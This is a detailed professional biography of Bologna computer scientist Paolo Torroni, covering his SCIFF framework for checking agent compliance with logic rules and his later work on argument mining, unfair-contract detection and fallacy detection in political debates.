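# Paolo Torroni: a professional biography, from computational logic to legal language processing at Bologna

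## Education, academic posts and current role

Paolo Torroni is a computer scientist at the University of Bologna, where he is an associate professor and heads the Language Technologies Lab. For roughly the first fifteen years of his career, he worked on programs that use formal logic to reason and interact with one another. His best-known result from that time is SCIFF, a framework for checking whether software agents follow agreed rules. Since 2015 he has worked mostly on the computer analysis of language. He and the machine-learning researcher Marco Lippi built software that finds arguments in text. They also worked with the legal scholar Giovanni Sartor and others to build CLAUDETTE, which detects potentially unfair clauses in online contracts. Such clauses may breach EU consumer law by tilting rights and duties against the consumer.

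### Education and appointments

Torroni took his doctorate in electronic and information engineering at Bologna in 2002. Paola Mello and Maurelio Boari supervised his dissertation, "Reasoning and interaction in logic-based multi-agent systems", according to *Paolo Torroni*, the curriculum vitae on his university page. A multi-agent system is a set of autonomous programs that act and exchange messages, such as a buyer's program haggling with several sellers' programs. The thesis belongs to computational logic, which uses formal logic to represent knowledge and compute conclusions from it. The usual tool is logic programming, in which the programmer writes facts and rules and the computer derives answers from them.

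Torroni worked on abduction from the start of his research. The earliest item in dblp's *Paolo Torroni*, his entry in an online bibliography of computer science, is "An Implementation for Abductive Logic Agents" (1999), which he wrote with Mello, Anna Ciampolini, Evelina Lamma and Cesare Stefanelli. Abduction is reasoning from an observation to assumptions that would explain it. Suppose a program has two rules, that a parcel is late if the courier is on strike and that it is late if the address is wrong. Given a strike, the program can deduce that the parcel will be late. Given only a late parcel, an abductive program returns "strike" and "wrong address" as possible explanations. If it also has a rule that no parcel arrives on time during a strike, and is told that another parcel arrived on time today, it rules out the strike and returns only the wrong address. This kind of reasoning suits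 agents because an agent rarely sees everything that the others do.

Between 2000 and 2003 he also spent several periods abroad, mainly in the Department of Computing at Imperial College London, first as an occasional PhD student and later as an academic visitor. There he worked with Francesca Toni and Fariba Sadri on agents that negotiate. The three published together in 2001, 2002 and 2003, and their 2003 work dealt with agents that bargain over shared resources. Torroni and Toni edited a workshop volume after a 2005 meeting in London and were still writing papers together in 2011.

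Torroni held several postdoctoral scholarships from 2002 to 2005, when the University of Bologna appointed him assistant professor. In 2015 he became associate professor of information processing systems in the Department of Computer Science and Engineering.

His CV also records two national scientific qualifications. A national committee awards these after assessing a candidate's record. They make the candidate eligible for a professorship at a given rank, but a university must still open a position and choose someone for it. Torroni qualified as an associate professor in 2012 and was appointed three years later. In 2018 he qualified as a full professor, in information processing systems and informatics, but in June 2026 his University of Bologna staff profile, *Paolo Torroni*, still listed him as an associate professor. The university's research catalog, *TORRONI, PAOLO*, lists him as a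 permanent professor of the "second tier", the Italian administrative term for the same rank.

He has also been a visiting fellow of the European University Institute, a postgraduate and research institution near Florence. The dates are unclear, but the fellowship had presumably ended by 2026, since the lab's website describes it in the present tense and the 2026 profile in the past. Lippi also held a fellowship there.

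### From agents to language

Torroni reports more than 180 articles, with over 5,000 citations on Google Scholar and an h-index of 35, meaning that 35 of his publications have at least 35 citations each. As of August 2025, dblp lists 175 items: 90 papers in conference and workshop proceedings, 50 journal items, 18 preprints, 12 edited volumes, four book chapters and an encyclopedia entry. Neither total is a count of separate pieces of research. In the dblp list, most of the preprints reappear as conference or journal papers, and at least nine of the 50 journal items are prefaces or introductions to special issues.

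The list is more useful for dating his change of field. By the end of 2014 he had 59 conference and workshop papers, nearly all on logic, agents or formal models of argument. None of the 31 he has added since is about multi-agent systems. The change came in 2015 with two papers he wrote with Lippi, "Context-Independent Claim Detection for Argument Mining" and "Argument Mining: A Machine Learning Perspective". Both are in natural language processing (NLP), the computer analysis and generation of human language. Argument mining is the branch of NLP that automatically detects claims, premises and the relations between them in text or speech. In "the council should close the road, because accidents there have doubled", a program should identify the first half as a claim and the second as a premise that supports it.

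Torroni was interested in arguments well before he began to look for them in text. By 2006 he was publishing on computational argumentation, the study of formal models of arguments and of the attack and support relations between them. His work that year dealt with how agents can reach agreement through argument. These models start with arguments that somebody has already written down. If one argument is that accidents have doubled and another is that the police merely changed how they count them, the second attacks the first, and the computer works out which arguments can be accepted together. From 2012 to 2014 Torroni published with Simone Gabbriellini and Nefise Yaglikci on "microdebates", a way of structuring online discussions. This work used arguments from ordinary people and predated his first papers on mining arguments automatically.

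Torroni's move into language processing can fairly be dated to 2015, but he continued to publish journal articles on agents until 2018, including one with Özgür Kafali on monitoring commitments that one agent delegates to another. He began publishing on legal texts in 2017, with a paper on finding claims in judgments of the EU Court of Justice and another on unfair clauses in consumer contracts. His earlier work had also dealt with law. In 2004 he and Ciampolini used abductive agents to model how a court weighs criminal evidence, and in 2005 and 2006 he published with Sartor on expressing obligations and prohibitions in the logic he was then using for agents.

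Torroni gives no reason for the move in his CV. The 2015 papers are also his first with Lippi, so the collaboration may have prompted the change, or he may have already decided to change course and then found the right partner.

The move brought a different way of judging results. Researchers can sometimes prove that a logic program behaves as intended. In a 2002 paper, for example, Torroni studied whether negotiation dialogues between agents come to an end, a question that can be answered with a proof. Nobody can prove that a program will recognize every claim in a newspaper article, so researchers ask people to mark a set of texts by hand, run the program on the same texts and count the agreements.

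Take a contract with 100 clauses, of which lawyers have marked 20 as potentially unfair. A program flags 25 clauses, and 15 of those are among the lawyers' 20. Its precision, the share of its detections that are right, is 15/25, or 0.60. Its recall, the share of true cases that it detects, is 15/20, or 0.75. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

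An ordinary average of precision and recall can make a poor program look good. A program that flags all 100 clauses has perfect recall but a precision of only 0.20, which gives an average of 0.60. Its F1 score is only 0.33, because the harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. Simple accuracy is an even worse guide here, because a program that flags nothing is correct on 80 of the 100 clauses but useless to a consumer.

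Torroni's more recent papers go beyond arguments and contracts. Several deal with speech, including detecting Parkinson's disease from recordings and collecting speech data responsibly for mental health research. Others concern large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict and generate language. *Sustainable Italian LLM Evaluation* (2025), which he wrote with Moroni, Pappacoda and other colleagues, is about how to test these models in Italian. With Jacopo D'Abramo and Andrea Zugarini, he also studied how well LLMs turn plain-language questions into SPARQL, a language for querying databases of linked facts.

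### The lab, teaching and editorial work

Much of this work comes out of the Language Technologies Lab. The latest events in the lab's undated staff list, *People*, are from 2023, so some of the job titles have probably changed. Andrea Galassi, the deputy director, earned his doctorate at Bologna in 2021 with work on combining deep neural networks with symbolic knowledge, meaning facts and rules of the kind Torroni started with. Federico Ruggeri, a postdoctoral fellow, studies how to give language systems knowledge that exists only as free text, and has applied the idea to legal documents and argument mining.

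The list includes four doctoral students. Eleonora Mancini works on argument mining from combined speech and text, and on vague clauses in privacy policies. Elena Palmieri studies text classification with few or no labeled examples, in a doctorate run jointly with the regional government of Emilia-Romagna. Gianmarco Pappacoda works on connecting LLMs to knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things, and Nicolò Donati works on systems that look up documents before they generate an answer. Giulia Grundler joined as a research assistant for ADELE, a European project on the analysis of legal texts in several languages. The list also includes Lippi, now an associate professor in Florence, who has long run projects with the lab and supervised students jointly with its members.

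Bologna has a second NLP group that is easily confused with Torroni's. Gianluca Moro, an associate professor in the same department, heads the research unit in text mining and NLP at the university's Cesena campus. None of the members listed on the group's page, the University of Bologna's *Meet the team!*, are in Torroni's lab. The Cesena group focuses more on summarizing text when training data or computing power is scarce, adding outside knowledge to language models, and checking facts by computer. The Maggioli Group wholly or partly funded the scholarships of several of its doctoral students. Both groups work on law. Moro's publications in the University of Bologna's *Gianluca Moro* include a 2026 dataset, made with Paolo Italiani and Luca Ragazzi, for detecting and explaining conflicts between statutes. Torroni's legal papers deal mostly with contracts, privacy policies and court decisions.

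His teaching still covers both halves of his career, as well as real-time systems. In the 2025/26 academic year, according to the University of Bologna's course list, he taught Natural Language Processing and part of a course on the fundamentals of AI and knowledge representation, both in the master's degree in Artificial Intelligence. Mancini was a tutor on the NLP course. Torroni's largest listed course, at 12 credits, was on real-time systems, for students of automation, electronic and electrical energy engineering. These systems must respond within a fixed deadline, as a controller on a production line does. His one research paper on the subject in dblp is a 2018 preprint with Zeynep Kiziltan and Eugenio Faldella on how long an urgent task may have to wait for a less urgent one. According to the university's list, the master's theses he has supervised recently are mostly about language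 models, including one that compares large and small models for processing insurance documents.

Torroni is a former director of the international master's degree in Artificial Intelligence, though his CV still lists the post as current. Ugo Dal Lago, a full professor of informatics in the same department, succeeded him sometime between February 2024 and April 2025. The University of Bologna's staff page *Ugo Dal Lago* listed him as director by April 2025, and the university still did so in March 2026. In June 2026 the *Advisory Board* page of the degree's University of Bologna website listed him as "coordinator" of the program, which seems to be another name for the same post.

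The University of Bologna still lists Torroni on three of the degree's committees, for quality assurance, study plans and international exchanges, but that list may also be old. University rules require the coordinator to sit on the quality assurance committee, and the three professors listed there are Torroni, Stefano Lodi and Samuele Salti. Since Dal Lago is not among them, the list most likely dates from Torroni's time as coordinator.

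Outside Bologna, Torroni has reviewed project proposals for the European Commission and for ministries in Luxembourg, Switzerland, Chile and Canada. He continued to work on conferences about agents after his own conference papers had moved to other subjects. All twelve proceedings volumes he helped edit are about agents, from a 2003 workshop in Melbourne on declarative agent languages to the 2016 edition of PRIMA, a conference on multi-agent systems, in Phuket. Four come from the workshop series Computational Logic in Multi-Agent Systems. His editorial boards cover a wider range of subjects and include *Fundamenta Informaticae*, a journal of theoretical computer science, *Argument & Computation*, and ACL Rolling Review, the shared paper-reviewing system of the main NLP conferences.

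## SCIFF: checking software agents with logic programs

Suppose anyone can send a program to trade in an online market. One company's program buys lamps from another company's program, and neither company will show the other its code. When the buyer complains that a lamp never came, the market's operator has to use only the messages between the two programs to decide who broke the rules.

Researchers call such a market an open agent society. Alberti's doctoral thesis, *A Computational Logic-based System for Specification and Verification of Agent Interaction*, uses "open" to mean both that any agent may join and that nobody can look inside the members or assume that they share goals. An operator who had an agent's code might be able to prove in advance that the agent will always follow the rules. Since the operator doesn't have the code and can only watch, the rules have to be about behavior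 that an outsider can see.

SCIFF, short for Social Constrained IF-and-only-IF, is a language for writing such rules and a procedure for checking messages against them. Torroni developed it with Paola Mello, his former doctoral supervisor, and Federico Chesani, both at Bologna, and with Marco Alberti, Marco Gavanelli and Evelina Lamma at the University of Ferrara. The work began in SOCS, an EU-funded project on agents and computational logic that ran from 2002 to 2005. Imperial College, where Torroni had been a visitor, was also a partner.

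It is hard to say exactly which parts are Torroni's. Alberti credits the definition of the proof procedure to Gavanelli, Lamma, Mello and Torroni. Alberti worked on the implementation, and Chesani wrote the Java side of SOCS-SI, the tool that connects SCIFF to running agents. Chesani wrote in his thesis that he found it almost impossible to separate his contribution from everyone else's.

### Events, expectations and rules

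The main publication is *Verifiable agent interaction in abductive logic programming* (Alberti, Chesani and colleagues, 2008), which presents the language, the procedure and the results about its correctness. It has 153 citations in Scopus. *Specification, Execution and Verification of Interaction Protocols* (Chesani, 2007) describes the same framework at greater length.

SCIFF starts from a log of events, each with a whole-number time. The entry H(order(anna, bruno, lamp), 10) records that Anna's agent ordered a lamp from Bruno's agent at time 10. H stands for "happened", and the full log is called the history. The person who writes the rules decides what counts as an event, which could be a message, a payment or a bank clerk handing over cash, as long as somebody records it.

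Expectations describe what the agents should or should not do. A positive expectation, E(deliver(bruno, anna, lamp), T1), means that Bruno's agent should deliver the lamp at some time T1. A negative expectation, EN(charge(bruno, anna, lamp), T2), means that it should not charge Anna for the lamp at any time T2. The group chose the word "expectation" because an outside observer cannot force an agent to do anything.

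Social integrity constraints connect events to expectations. They are if-then rules, and a rule that a seller must deliver within five time units of an order looks like this:

H(order(Buyer, Seller, Item), T) → E(deliver(Seller, Buyer, Item), T1) ∧ T ≤ T1 ∧ T1 ≤ T + 5

Capitalized words are variables, so the rule covers every buyer, seller and item. A separate knowledge base holds background facts. The operator could store the deadline of five there and later change it without editing the rule.

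Agents may do anything that the rules do not forbid. Under the delivery rule, for example, Bruno's agent can also send Anna a catalog, and SCIFF will ignore it. Many communication protocols allow only the messages they list. Most implementations of TCP, which controls how computers exchange data over the internet, reset the connection when any other message arrives. That would be too strict for a market of independent traders.

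### From a log to a verdict

In ordinary abduction, a program might assume a courier strike to explain a late parcel. The assumptions in SCIFF are expectations, and later events can confirm or refute them. Given a knowledge base KB, a history HAP and a set of constraints IC, the procedure looks for a set of expectations Δ such that

KB ∪ HAP ∪ Δ ⊨ IC

The background facts, the recorded events and the expectations must together make every constraint true. Δ must not contradict itself, for example by containing both E(p) and EN(p) for the same event p. It must also agree with the history, which must contain H(p) for every E(p) in Δ and no H(p) for any EN(p) in Δ. A finished log complies with the rules if at least one such Δ exists.

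The procedure builds this set as events arrive. It sorts expectations into pending, fulfilled and violated, and keeps its partial results so that it doesn't have to go through the whole log again after each new message. It extends the IFF procedure of Tze Ho Fung and Robert Kowalski, which could not take in new events during a computation.

Take a log with two entries:

H(order(anna, bruno, lamp), 10)

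H(deliver(bruno, anna, lamp), 13)

The order matches the left side of the delivery rule, with T = 10. SCIFF therefore abduces the expectation E(deliver(bruno, anna, lamp), T1), with T1 between 10 and 15, and marks it as pending. When the delivery arrives, the procedure opens two branches, one in which this is the expected delivery and another in which the expected delivery is still to come. The first branch sets T1 to 13, which is within the limits, and the expectation becomes fulfilled. When the operator closes the log, nothing is pending in that branch, so it succeeds. The log is compliant because one successful branch is enough.

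Now suppose the delivery comes at time 17. The order creates the same expectation, but matching it to the delivery would set T1 to 17, which exceeds the rule's limit of 15, so that branch fails. In the other branch, the deadline has passed without a suitable delivery, and SCIFF marks the expectation as violated. Both branches fail, so the log breaks the rule.

If the operator checks the log at time 12 and finds only the order, SCIFF cannot give a verdict yet. If the rule had no deadline, the expectation would stay pending until the operator declared the log complete. An open-ended ban also stays pending until then, unless the agent sends a forbidden message, which violates the ban at once.

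Rules can also allow alternatives. In Chesani's example, Alice asks Bob for his phone number, and Bob must either send it or refuse in less than ten time units. A second rule forbids him to refuse once he has sent it. SCIFF follows one branch where it expects the number and another where it expects a refusal. When Alice asks at time 10 and Bob sends the number at time 12, the first branch succeeds.

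### What the proofs guarantee

The group proved three properties of the procedure, including soundness and completeness. Soundness means that whenever the procedure succeeds, its answer meets the logical definition of compliance. Completeness means that if some set of expectations makes the log compliant, the procedure has a successful derivation that uses only expectations from that set. Both results hold for closed logs and logs that are still growing, provided the rules follow certain restrictions on how variables appear. The completeness theorems also require that any goal the rule-writer sets for the society contain no variables.

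Termination, the guarantee that the computation stops, needs stronger conditions. The most important is that the rules be acyclic, so that no chain of rules leads back to its starting point or continues forever. A rule under which every expected reminder creates an expectation of another, later reminder would violate this condition. Chesani's further conditions are that the solver that handles limits such as T1 ≤ 15 always stops, that the history is finite, and that the procedure finishes working on earlier events before it takes in a new one.

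Gavanelli, Lamma and Mello wrote the two 2005 technical reports containing the detailed proofs, according to the publication list on the University of Bologna's *The SCIFF framework*. The theorems apply to the procedure as the group defined it on paper, so its implementation in Prolog and a companion language, Constraint Handling Rules, could still have bugs.

The group also made a version called g-SCIFF, which generates possible logs instead of reading one. A designer can use it before any trading starts, for instance to test whether a payment protocol guarantees that a buyer who pays will receive the goods.

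### Obligation, prohibition and permission

A rule that a seller must deliver is close to a legal obligation, and the group designed expectations with deontic logic in mind, the formal study of obligation, prohibition and permission. With Giovanni Sartor, the group worked out the connection in *Mapping Deontic Operators to Abductive Expectations* (Alberti, Lamma and colleagues, 2006). The paper's main purpose was to let SCIFF check whether agents obeyed a norm, provided someone could translate that norm into expectations.

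In a 2005 workshop version with the same title, Alberti, Gavanelli and colleagues give the translation:

| Norm | In SCIFF | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A is obligatory | E(A) | Bruno must deliver the lamp |
| A is forbidden | EN(A) | Bruno must not charge Anna twice |
| A is permitted | ¬EN(A) | Bruno may send a catalog |
| Not doing A is permitted | ¬E(A) | Bruno need not send a catalog |

The sign ¬ means "not". The last two rows depend on the difference between having no expectation and expecting that something will not happen. If nobody expects Bruno to send a catalog, he can still send one without doing anything wrong, but he does wrong by sending one if people expect him not to.

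Some principles of deontic logic follow directly from the translation. For example, an action cannot be both obligatory and forbidden, because SCIFF already rejects any set that contains both E(A) and EN(A). Other principles need an extra rule, such as E(A) → ¬EN(A), which the group adds to state that an obligatory action is also permitted. SCIFF can also express obligations with deadlines, such as a duty to answer a request within two time units.

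The match between deontic logic and SCIFF is not perfect. Suppose a buyer has a duty to accept or refuse an offer. In deontic logic this is one duty with two ways to meet it, and it implies neither a duty to accept nor a duty to refuse. A SCIFF rule can only express "an acceptance is expected, or a refusal is expected". The difference hardly matters when checking a finished log, since either answer passes, but it would matter when reasoning about the buyer's duties.

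The underlying theories of meaning also differ. Deontic logicians usually explain an obligation through possible worlds where everyone does what they should (Kripke semantics), while SCIFF relies on assumptions that fit a recorded history. Alberti and colleagues defend the translation by showing a similarity between the two approaches, but accept that expectations and norms can be quite different philosophically. A more practical gap is that the 2005 framework had no means of recovering from a violation or minimizing the number of violations, although much of contract law deals with what happens after someone breaks a promise.

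The paper is an early link between Torroni's work on logic and his work on law, and the group soon applied SCIFF to business contracts. The Ferrara researchers Alberti, Gavanelli and Lamma also continued to work on norms. In *Deon+*, they extended the translation to distinguish, for example, a duty to do something at some point from a duty to do it all the time. In his later projects with Sartor, Torroni started from the wording of legal documents rather than logical rules.

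### Commitments that change over time

Torroni and his Bologna colleagues partly filled the gap about broken promises with their work on commitments. A commitment is a promise from one agent, the debtor, to another, the creditor. The debtor can keep, cancel or delegate it, and the creditor can release the debtor from it. Software that monitors commitments must therefore track how each one changes.

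For this they used the event calculus, a logic for working out when facts are true from the events that start and end them. For example, a car is "on rental" from when a customer collects it until they return it. In *Commitment Tracking via the Reactive Event Calculus* (2009), Chesani, Mello and colleagues built a version on top of SCIFF that updates its conclusions whenever a new event arrives. They proved that its answers are correct and that later events never overturn them.

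*A Retrospective on the Reactive Event Calculus and Commitment Modeling Language* (Torroni, Chesani and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the idea with a car rental. The rental company promises that the car will not break down for the first two days. If it does, the company must replace it within 24 hours. If a customer picks up the car at noon on Monday and it breaks down at nine on Tuesday morning, the company has violated its first commitment. That violation creates a second commitment, to provide another car by nine on Wednesday morning. A breakdown on Thursday would create no such duty, because the two days are over.

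Özgür Kafalı and Torroni used the same calculus to find out why two agents disagree about a commitment. This can happen when one of them delegates it badly, for example when a seller gives a courier a later deadline than it promised the customer.

### Limits and later use

The biggest limitation of SCIFF is that somebody has to write the rules in logic, which is harder than it looks, even for the delivery rule. Suppose Anna orders one lamp at time 10 and another at time 11, and Bruno delivers a single lamp at time 13. The two orders create two expectations, but the one delivery matches both, so SCIFF reports that Bruno has complied. The procedure is working correctly, but the rule is wrong because it has no order number to tell the lamps apart. The group's examples usually include a dialogue identifier, which can prevent this kind of mistake, but the proofs of soundness and completeness cannot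 show that a rule-writer forgot one.

SCIFF also cannot interpret ordinary language. If a contract promises delivery "within a reasonable time", a person must choose a number before SCIFF can check the deadline. It also relies on the log being accurate. If Bruno's agent reports a delivery that never took place and the operator records it as an event, SCIFF treats the expectation as fulfilled.

The group tried to make the rules easier to write. Chesani, Mello and colleagues (2011) describe a system called CLIMB in *Modeling and verifying business processes and choreographies through the abductive proof procedure*, a survey of their work. Users draw a business process as a diagram, and software translates it into SCIFF. They don't have to write the notation themselves, but they still have to decide exactly what each rule is. The group also built an add-on for ProM, a program for analyzing business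 records, that separates past cases that followed the rules from those that did not.

There is less evidence about speed. Chesani reports that experiments with combinatorial auctions, in which people bid on bundles of goods, showed that SCIFF could handle problems of realistic size. Torroni and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that nobody had yet systematically evaluated the efficiency of the reactive event calculus. They added that a fair comparison with rival systems would be difficult because the field had no suitable benchmarks.

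Other researchers built on the work. In 2011 Akın Günay and Pınar Yolum used the reactive event calculus to detect conflicting commitments, so that an agent can predict a violation. Yolum had already worked with Torroni and others on a 2009 book chapter about commitments and expectations. Wider adoption was slow. In *Representing and monitoring social commitments using the event calculus*, Chesani, Mello and colleagues (2012) wrote that the take-up of commitments as a way to design agent systems was "yet to come", after more than a decade of research. They blamed this partly on shortcomings in the existing languages, which they tried to fix.

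A decade later, *Self-checking Logical Agents* (2021) described both SCIFF and the reactive event calculus, and compared SCIFF's expectations with the paper's own rules. Those rules let an agent check its own properties as it runs, whereas SCIFF was made for observers who can see only what the agent does.

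## Argumentation: mining arguments from text and using them in chatbots

SCIFF works only if somebody writes its rules in logic. Similarly, somebody must turn what people say into arguments and attacks before a computer can reason about them with a formal model of argument. Torroni first tried having participants in online discussions do this themselves. From 2015 he worked on software that finds arguments in ordinary text.

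### Arguments from online discussions

In the earlier example, one person argued that the council should close a road because accidents had doubled, and another replied that the police had merely changed how they count them. A third person might add that hospital admissions from the road have doubled too. Abstract argumentation, the simplest of the formal models, represents this exchange as three arguments and two attacks. Nothing attacks the point about hospital admissions, so the computer accepts it and rejects the point about counting. It can then accept the argument for closing the road, because the only objection to it has failed.

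The calculation is easy once somebody has supplied the arguments and attacks, but supplying them is a lot of work for a discussion with thousands of comments. In *Bottom-up argumentation*, Toni and Torroni (2012) proposed that users do this work as they write. Users distinguish comments from the opinions behind them and mark which comments support which opinions. Software can then translate the discussion into assumption-based argumentation, a model where every argument rests on stated assumptions that other arguments can attack. Toni and Torroni applied the method to a Facebook discussion. The approach is "bottom-up" because no expert interprets the discussion.

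That still took users a lot of effort. Torroni and Simone Gabbriellini, a researcher at Paris-Sorbonne, reduced the work to adding two kinds of tag to tweets. Users put `$$` before an opinion they support and `!$` before one they oppose. In the road example, the second person would add `$$countingChanged` and `!$accidentsDoubled`. Because both tags are in the same tweet, the software records an attack by the first opinion on the second. Each further tweet with the same pair adds one to the attack's weight.

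The software uses these weights to rank the arguments. An argument ranks low if the software must disregard a lot of conflict before the argument becomes acceptable. In *Capturing Bottom-Up Argumentation*, Torroni and Gabbriellini preferred ranking arguments to accepting or rejecting them, and compared this to the way a search engine orders web pages without rejecting them. They also wanted to keep minority arguments from being discarded.

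Torroni and Gabbriellini acknowledged that their scheme cannot express support and that its weights do not reflect the quality of an attack. Reposting a message also increases its weight, so a few persistent users could make a poor objection look strong.

The microdebates papers also show Torroni's interests shifting. In *Large scale agreements via microdebates* (2012), Gabbriellini and Torroni intended the method for both social networks and "massive multi-agent systems". The abstract of their journal article, *Microdebates* (2016), mentions social networks but not multi-agent systems.

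### Finding claims by sentence structure

Argument mining programs work on text as people wrote it, without needing tags. Torroni took up the subject with Marco Lippi, who was then in the same department at Bologna and had previously worked on predicting where metals bind to proteins. Both problems involve labeling positions in a sequence, which in argument mining can mean finding the words that make up a claim.

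One of the leading systems for finding claims at the time came from IBM's Debater project, which aimed to build a program that could help people debate. It needed to know the topic in advance. Lippi and Torroni, in *Context-Independent Claim Detection for Argument Mining*, wanted to do without this information, because discussions on social media often drift from one topic to another. They relied on the structure of sentences instead. Two examples from their data show why this could work:

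- A significant number of republicans assert that hereditary monarchy is unfair and elitist.
- Critics believe that regulation of online gambling is a better alternative.

The subjects have nothing in common, but the grammar is almost the same. Somebody asserts or believes something, and the claim follows the word "that". Brackets make the structure of the second sentence visible:

[Critics] [believe [that [regulation of online gambling] [is a better alternative]]]

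A parse tree represents the same nesting as a diagram, with the whole sentence at the top and single words at the bottom. To compare two trees, the program uses a tree kernel, a function that measures how many pieces they share:

K(T₁, T₂) = Σ Σ Δ(n₁, n₂)

The sums run over every pair of nodes, with n₁ from one tree and n₂ from the other. Δ is higher when the trees share more pieces at those two nodes. The "that" clauses in the two examples score well against each other because both contain a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase with "is".

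A support vector machine, a standard machine-learning method, then compares each new sentence x with labeled examples:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x)

Here yᵢ is +1 if example i contains a claim and −1 if it doesn't, and αᵢ is a weight that the program learns during training. If the sum is positive, the new sentence is closer to the examples with claims, and the program flags it.

Structure is only a clue, though. "Witnesses said that the train was late" has the same structure but may just report a fact. Another example of a claim from Lippi and Torroni, "The difficulty and cost of becoming a delegate is small", has no "that" clause. So the program has to learn many patterns, including comparisons and conclusions that begin with "thus".

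Lippi and Torroni tested the method on 315 Wikipedia articles from IBM, with 1,332 labeled claims on 33 topics. They trained the program on all the topics but one, took its 200 highest-ranked sentences for the remaining topic, and repeated this for every topic. On average, about 20 of the 200 were labeled claims. A perfect program would have found about 39, because most topics had far fewer than 200 claims. The F1 score was 0.168, compared with 0.142 for a program that looked only at which words a sentence contained and 0.050 for random selection. IBM's system scored 0.160 even though it was given the topic, but it was tested on an older version of the data, so the comparison is rough.

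These scores probably understate how well the method worked. IBM's annotators had marked only claims relevant to the given topic, so the program lost points for finding others. Under the topic of endangered species, for example, identifying "Simple logic instructs that more people will require more food" as a claim counted as an error. The program did much better on 90 persuasive essays, with an F1 score of 0.714, but almost every sentence in those essays contained a claim or a premise.

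### The 2016 survey and MARGOT

Lippi and Torroni (2016) surveyed the new field for a general computer science audience in *Argumentation Mining*. They divided the work into steps: finding the sentences that contain arguments, marking where each claim or premise begins and ends, and working out how the pieces relate. Most programs at the time handled one of these steps for one kind of text, such as court decisions or student essays.

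Few people outside the field could use such programs. Lippi and Torroni (2016) presented MARGOT, a website where anyone could paste in a text and see its claims in bold and its premises in italics. They trained it on a larger IBM collection of 547 Wikipedia articles, with 2,294 claims and 4,690 premises. MARGOT uses one tree-kernel program to find sentences with claims and another to find those with premises. A third program goes through these sentences word by word to decide where each claim or premise starts and stops.

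MARGOT scored an F1 of 0.175 for sentences with claims and 0.167 for those with premises. The version that used only words scored 0.169 and 0.139, so the parse trees helped noticeably with premises but hardly with claims. About nine in ten of the sentences that MARGOT flagged had no matching label in IBM's data, although some contained claims about other topics. It captured 54% of claims in full when marking their boundaries.

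Lippi and Torroni also tried MARGOT on texts that nobody had labeled. It found claims in 34% of the sentences in ten Wikipedia articles on controversial subjects and in 10% of the sentences in ten other articles. In *The New York Times*, it found many claims in a story about a science teacher's grasp of climate change and only one in a story about an ice festival. These differences are in the expected direction, but without labels they can't show how often MARGOT was right. In the Wikipedia article on Giardini Naxos, a seaside town in Sicily, it found no claims but marked eight of the 18 sentences as premises, which is hard to defend.

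MARGOT also left out the last step described in the survey. It could highlight a claim and a premise but not detect whether one supported the other, so its output was not yet the network of arguments that a formal model requires.

### Claims in the 2015 UK election debate

A speaker's voice might help show when they are making a claim, but written text leaves it out. Lippi and Torroni (2016), in *Argument Mining from Speech*, tested this on the televised debate of April 2, 2015, between the leaders of seven British parties. They cut the speeches of David Cameron, Nick Clegg and Ed Miliband into 386 fragments, and two annotators labeled each one as containing a claim or not. Before the annotators discussed their differences, their agreement was 0.53 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

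For the voice, Lippi and Torroni used measurements of how a sound's energy is spread over low and high frequencies. They tested the program with an exact transcript and with the output of Google's speech recognition, each with and without the voice data. The F1 scores were as follows:

| Input | Cameron | Clegg | Miliband |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.469 | 0.443 | 0.304 |
| Exact transcript | 0.552 | 0.506 | 0.587 |
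| Exact transcript and voice | 0.612 | 0.590 | 0.625 |
| Speech recognition | 0.482 | 0.505 | 0.313 |
| Speech recognition and voice | 0.526 | 0.525 | 0.293 |

Adding voice data improved every result except the one for Miliband that used speech recognition. In that case, the recognized text was so poor that the program did no better than guessing. The study was small and covered only one debate. Lippi and Torroni also trained and tested the program separately for each politician, so it may have learned how Cameron sounds when he makes a claim rather than how speakers sound in general.

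The labels were debatable too. In one fragment, Cameron mentioned 2 million new jobs and continued, "let's create a job for everyone who wants and needs one". The program classified this as a claim when it had only the text, but not when it also had the voice. Lippi and Torroni counted the change as an improvement because their annotators had found no claim there. But their definition of a claim included statements about what should be done, so Cameron's proposal could reasonably count as a claim.

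### Neural networks and fallacies

Lippi and Torroni's early text programs needed a parser to supply the structure of each sentence, while neural networks can learn useful patterns directly from labeled text. In *Multi-Task Attentive Residual Networks for Argument Mining* (2023), Andrea Galassi, Lippi and Torroni built a network that takes two pieces of text and predicts the type of each, whether they are linked and how. MARGOT lacked this linking step. The network's attention mechanism gives more weight to the words that matter most for a decision, and its residual connections carry information past some of the layers, which makes it easier to train. On five collections that included user comments, scientific papers and essays, it performed competitively with larger models and with models designed for a single collection.

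The lab also continued to work on speech, and in 2025 it ran a competition with Serena Villata of Université Côte d'Azur. *Overview of MM-ArgFallacy2025 on Multimodal Argumentative Fallacy Detection and Classification* (Mancini, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2025) describes its two tasks. In the detection task, a program had to decide whether a sentence from a US presidential debate contained a fallacy. In the classification task, it had to assign a fallacious sentence to one of six types: appeal to emotion, appeal to authority, personal attack, false cause, slippery slope and slogan. Teams could use the text, the audio or both, along with everything said earlier in the debate.

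The training data contained 18,925 sentences for detection and 3,388 for classification, although one table in the overview gives the second figure as 3,338. For the test, the organizers labeled two 2024 debates, Biden against Trump and Trump against Harris. They found 229 fallacies and 1,946 sentences without one. Three teams entered the classification task and two entered detection. The table gives the best F1 scores for the teams and for the organizers' simple baseline programs. For classification, the score is an average over the fallacy types, so rare types count as much as common ones.

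| Task and program | Text | Audio | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, best team | 0.486 | 0.356 | 0.461 |
| Classification, best baseline | 0.472 | 0.158 | 0.382 |
| Detection, best team | 0.253 | 0.210 | 0.224 |
| Detection, best baseline | 0.277 | 0.000 | 0.285 |

The audio carries some information about the type of fallacy, since the best team more than doubled the baseline's score using audio alone. But the best classification score with both inputs was lower than the best with text alone. In detection, adding audio raised the best baseline score only from 0.277 to 0.285, a tiny gain on a test with 229 fallacies. The best audio-only detector barely beat the 0.19 that a program would have scored if it had labelled every sentence a fallacy.

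One of the detection teams, Cantín Larumbe and Chust Vendrell, similarly found in *Argumentative Fallacy Detection in Political Debates* that their text models consistently did better than those that used audio, alone or with text. On their development data, a small language model they had trained for the task scored 0.34. A compressed version of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model from early 2025, scored 0.16 without such training.

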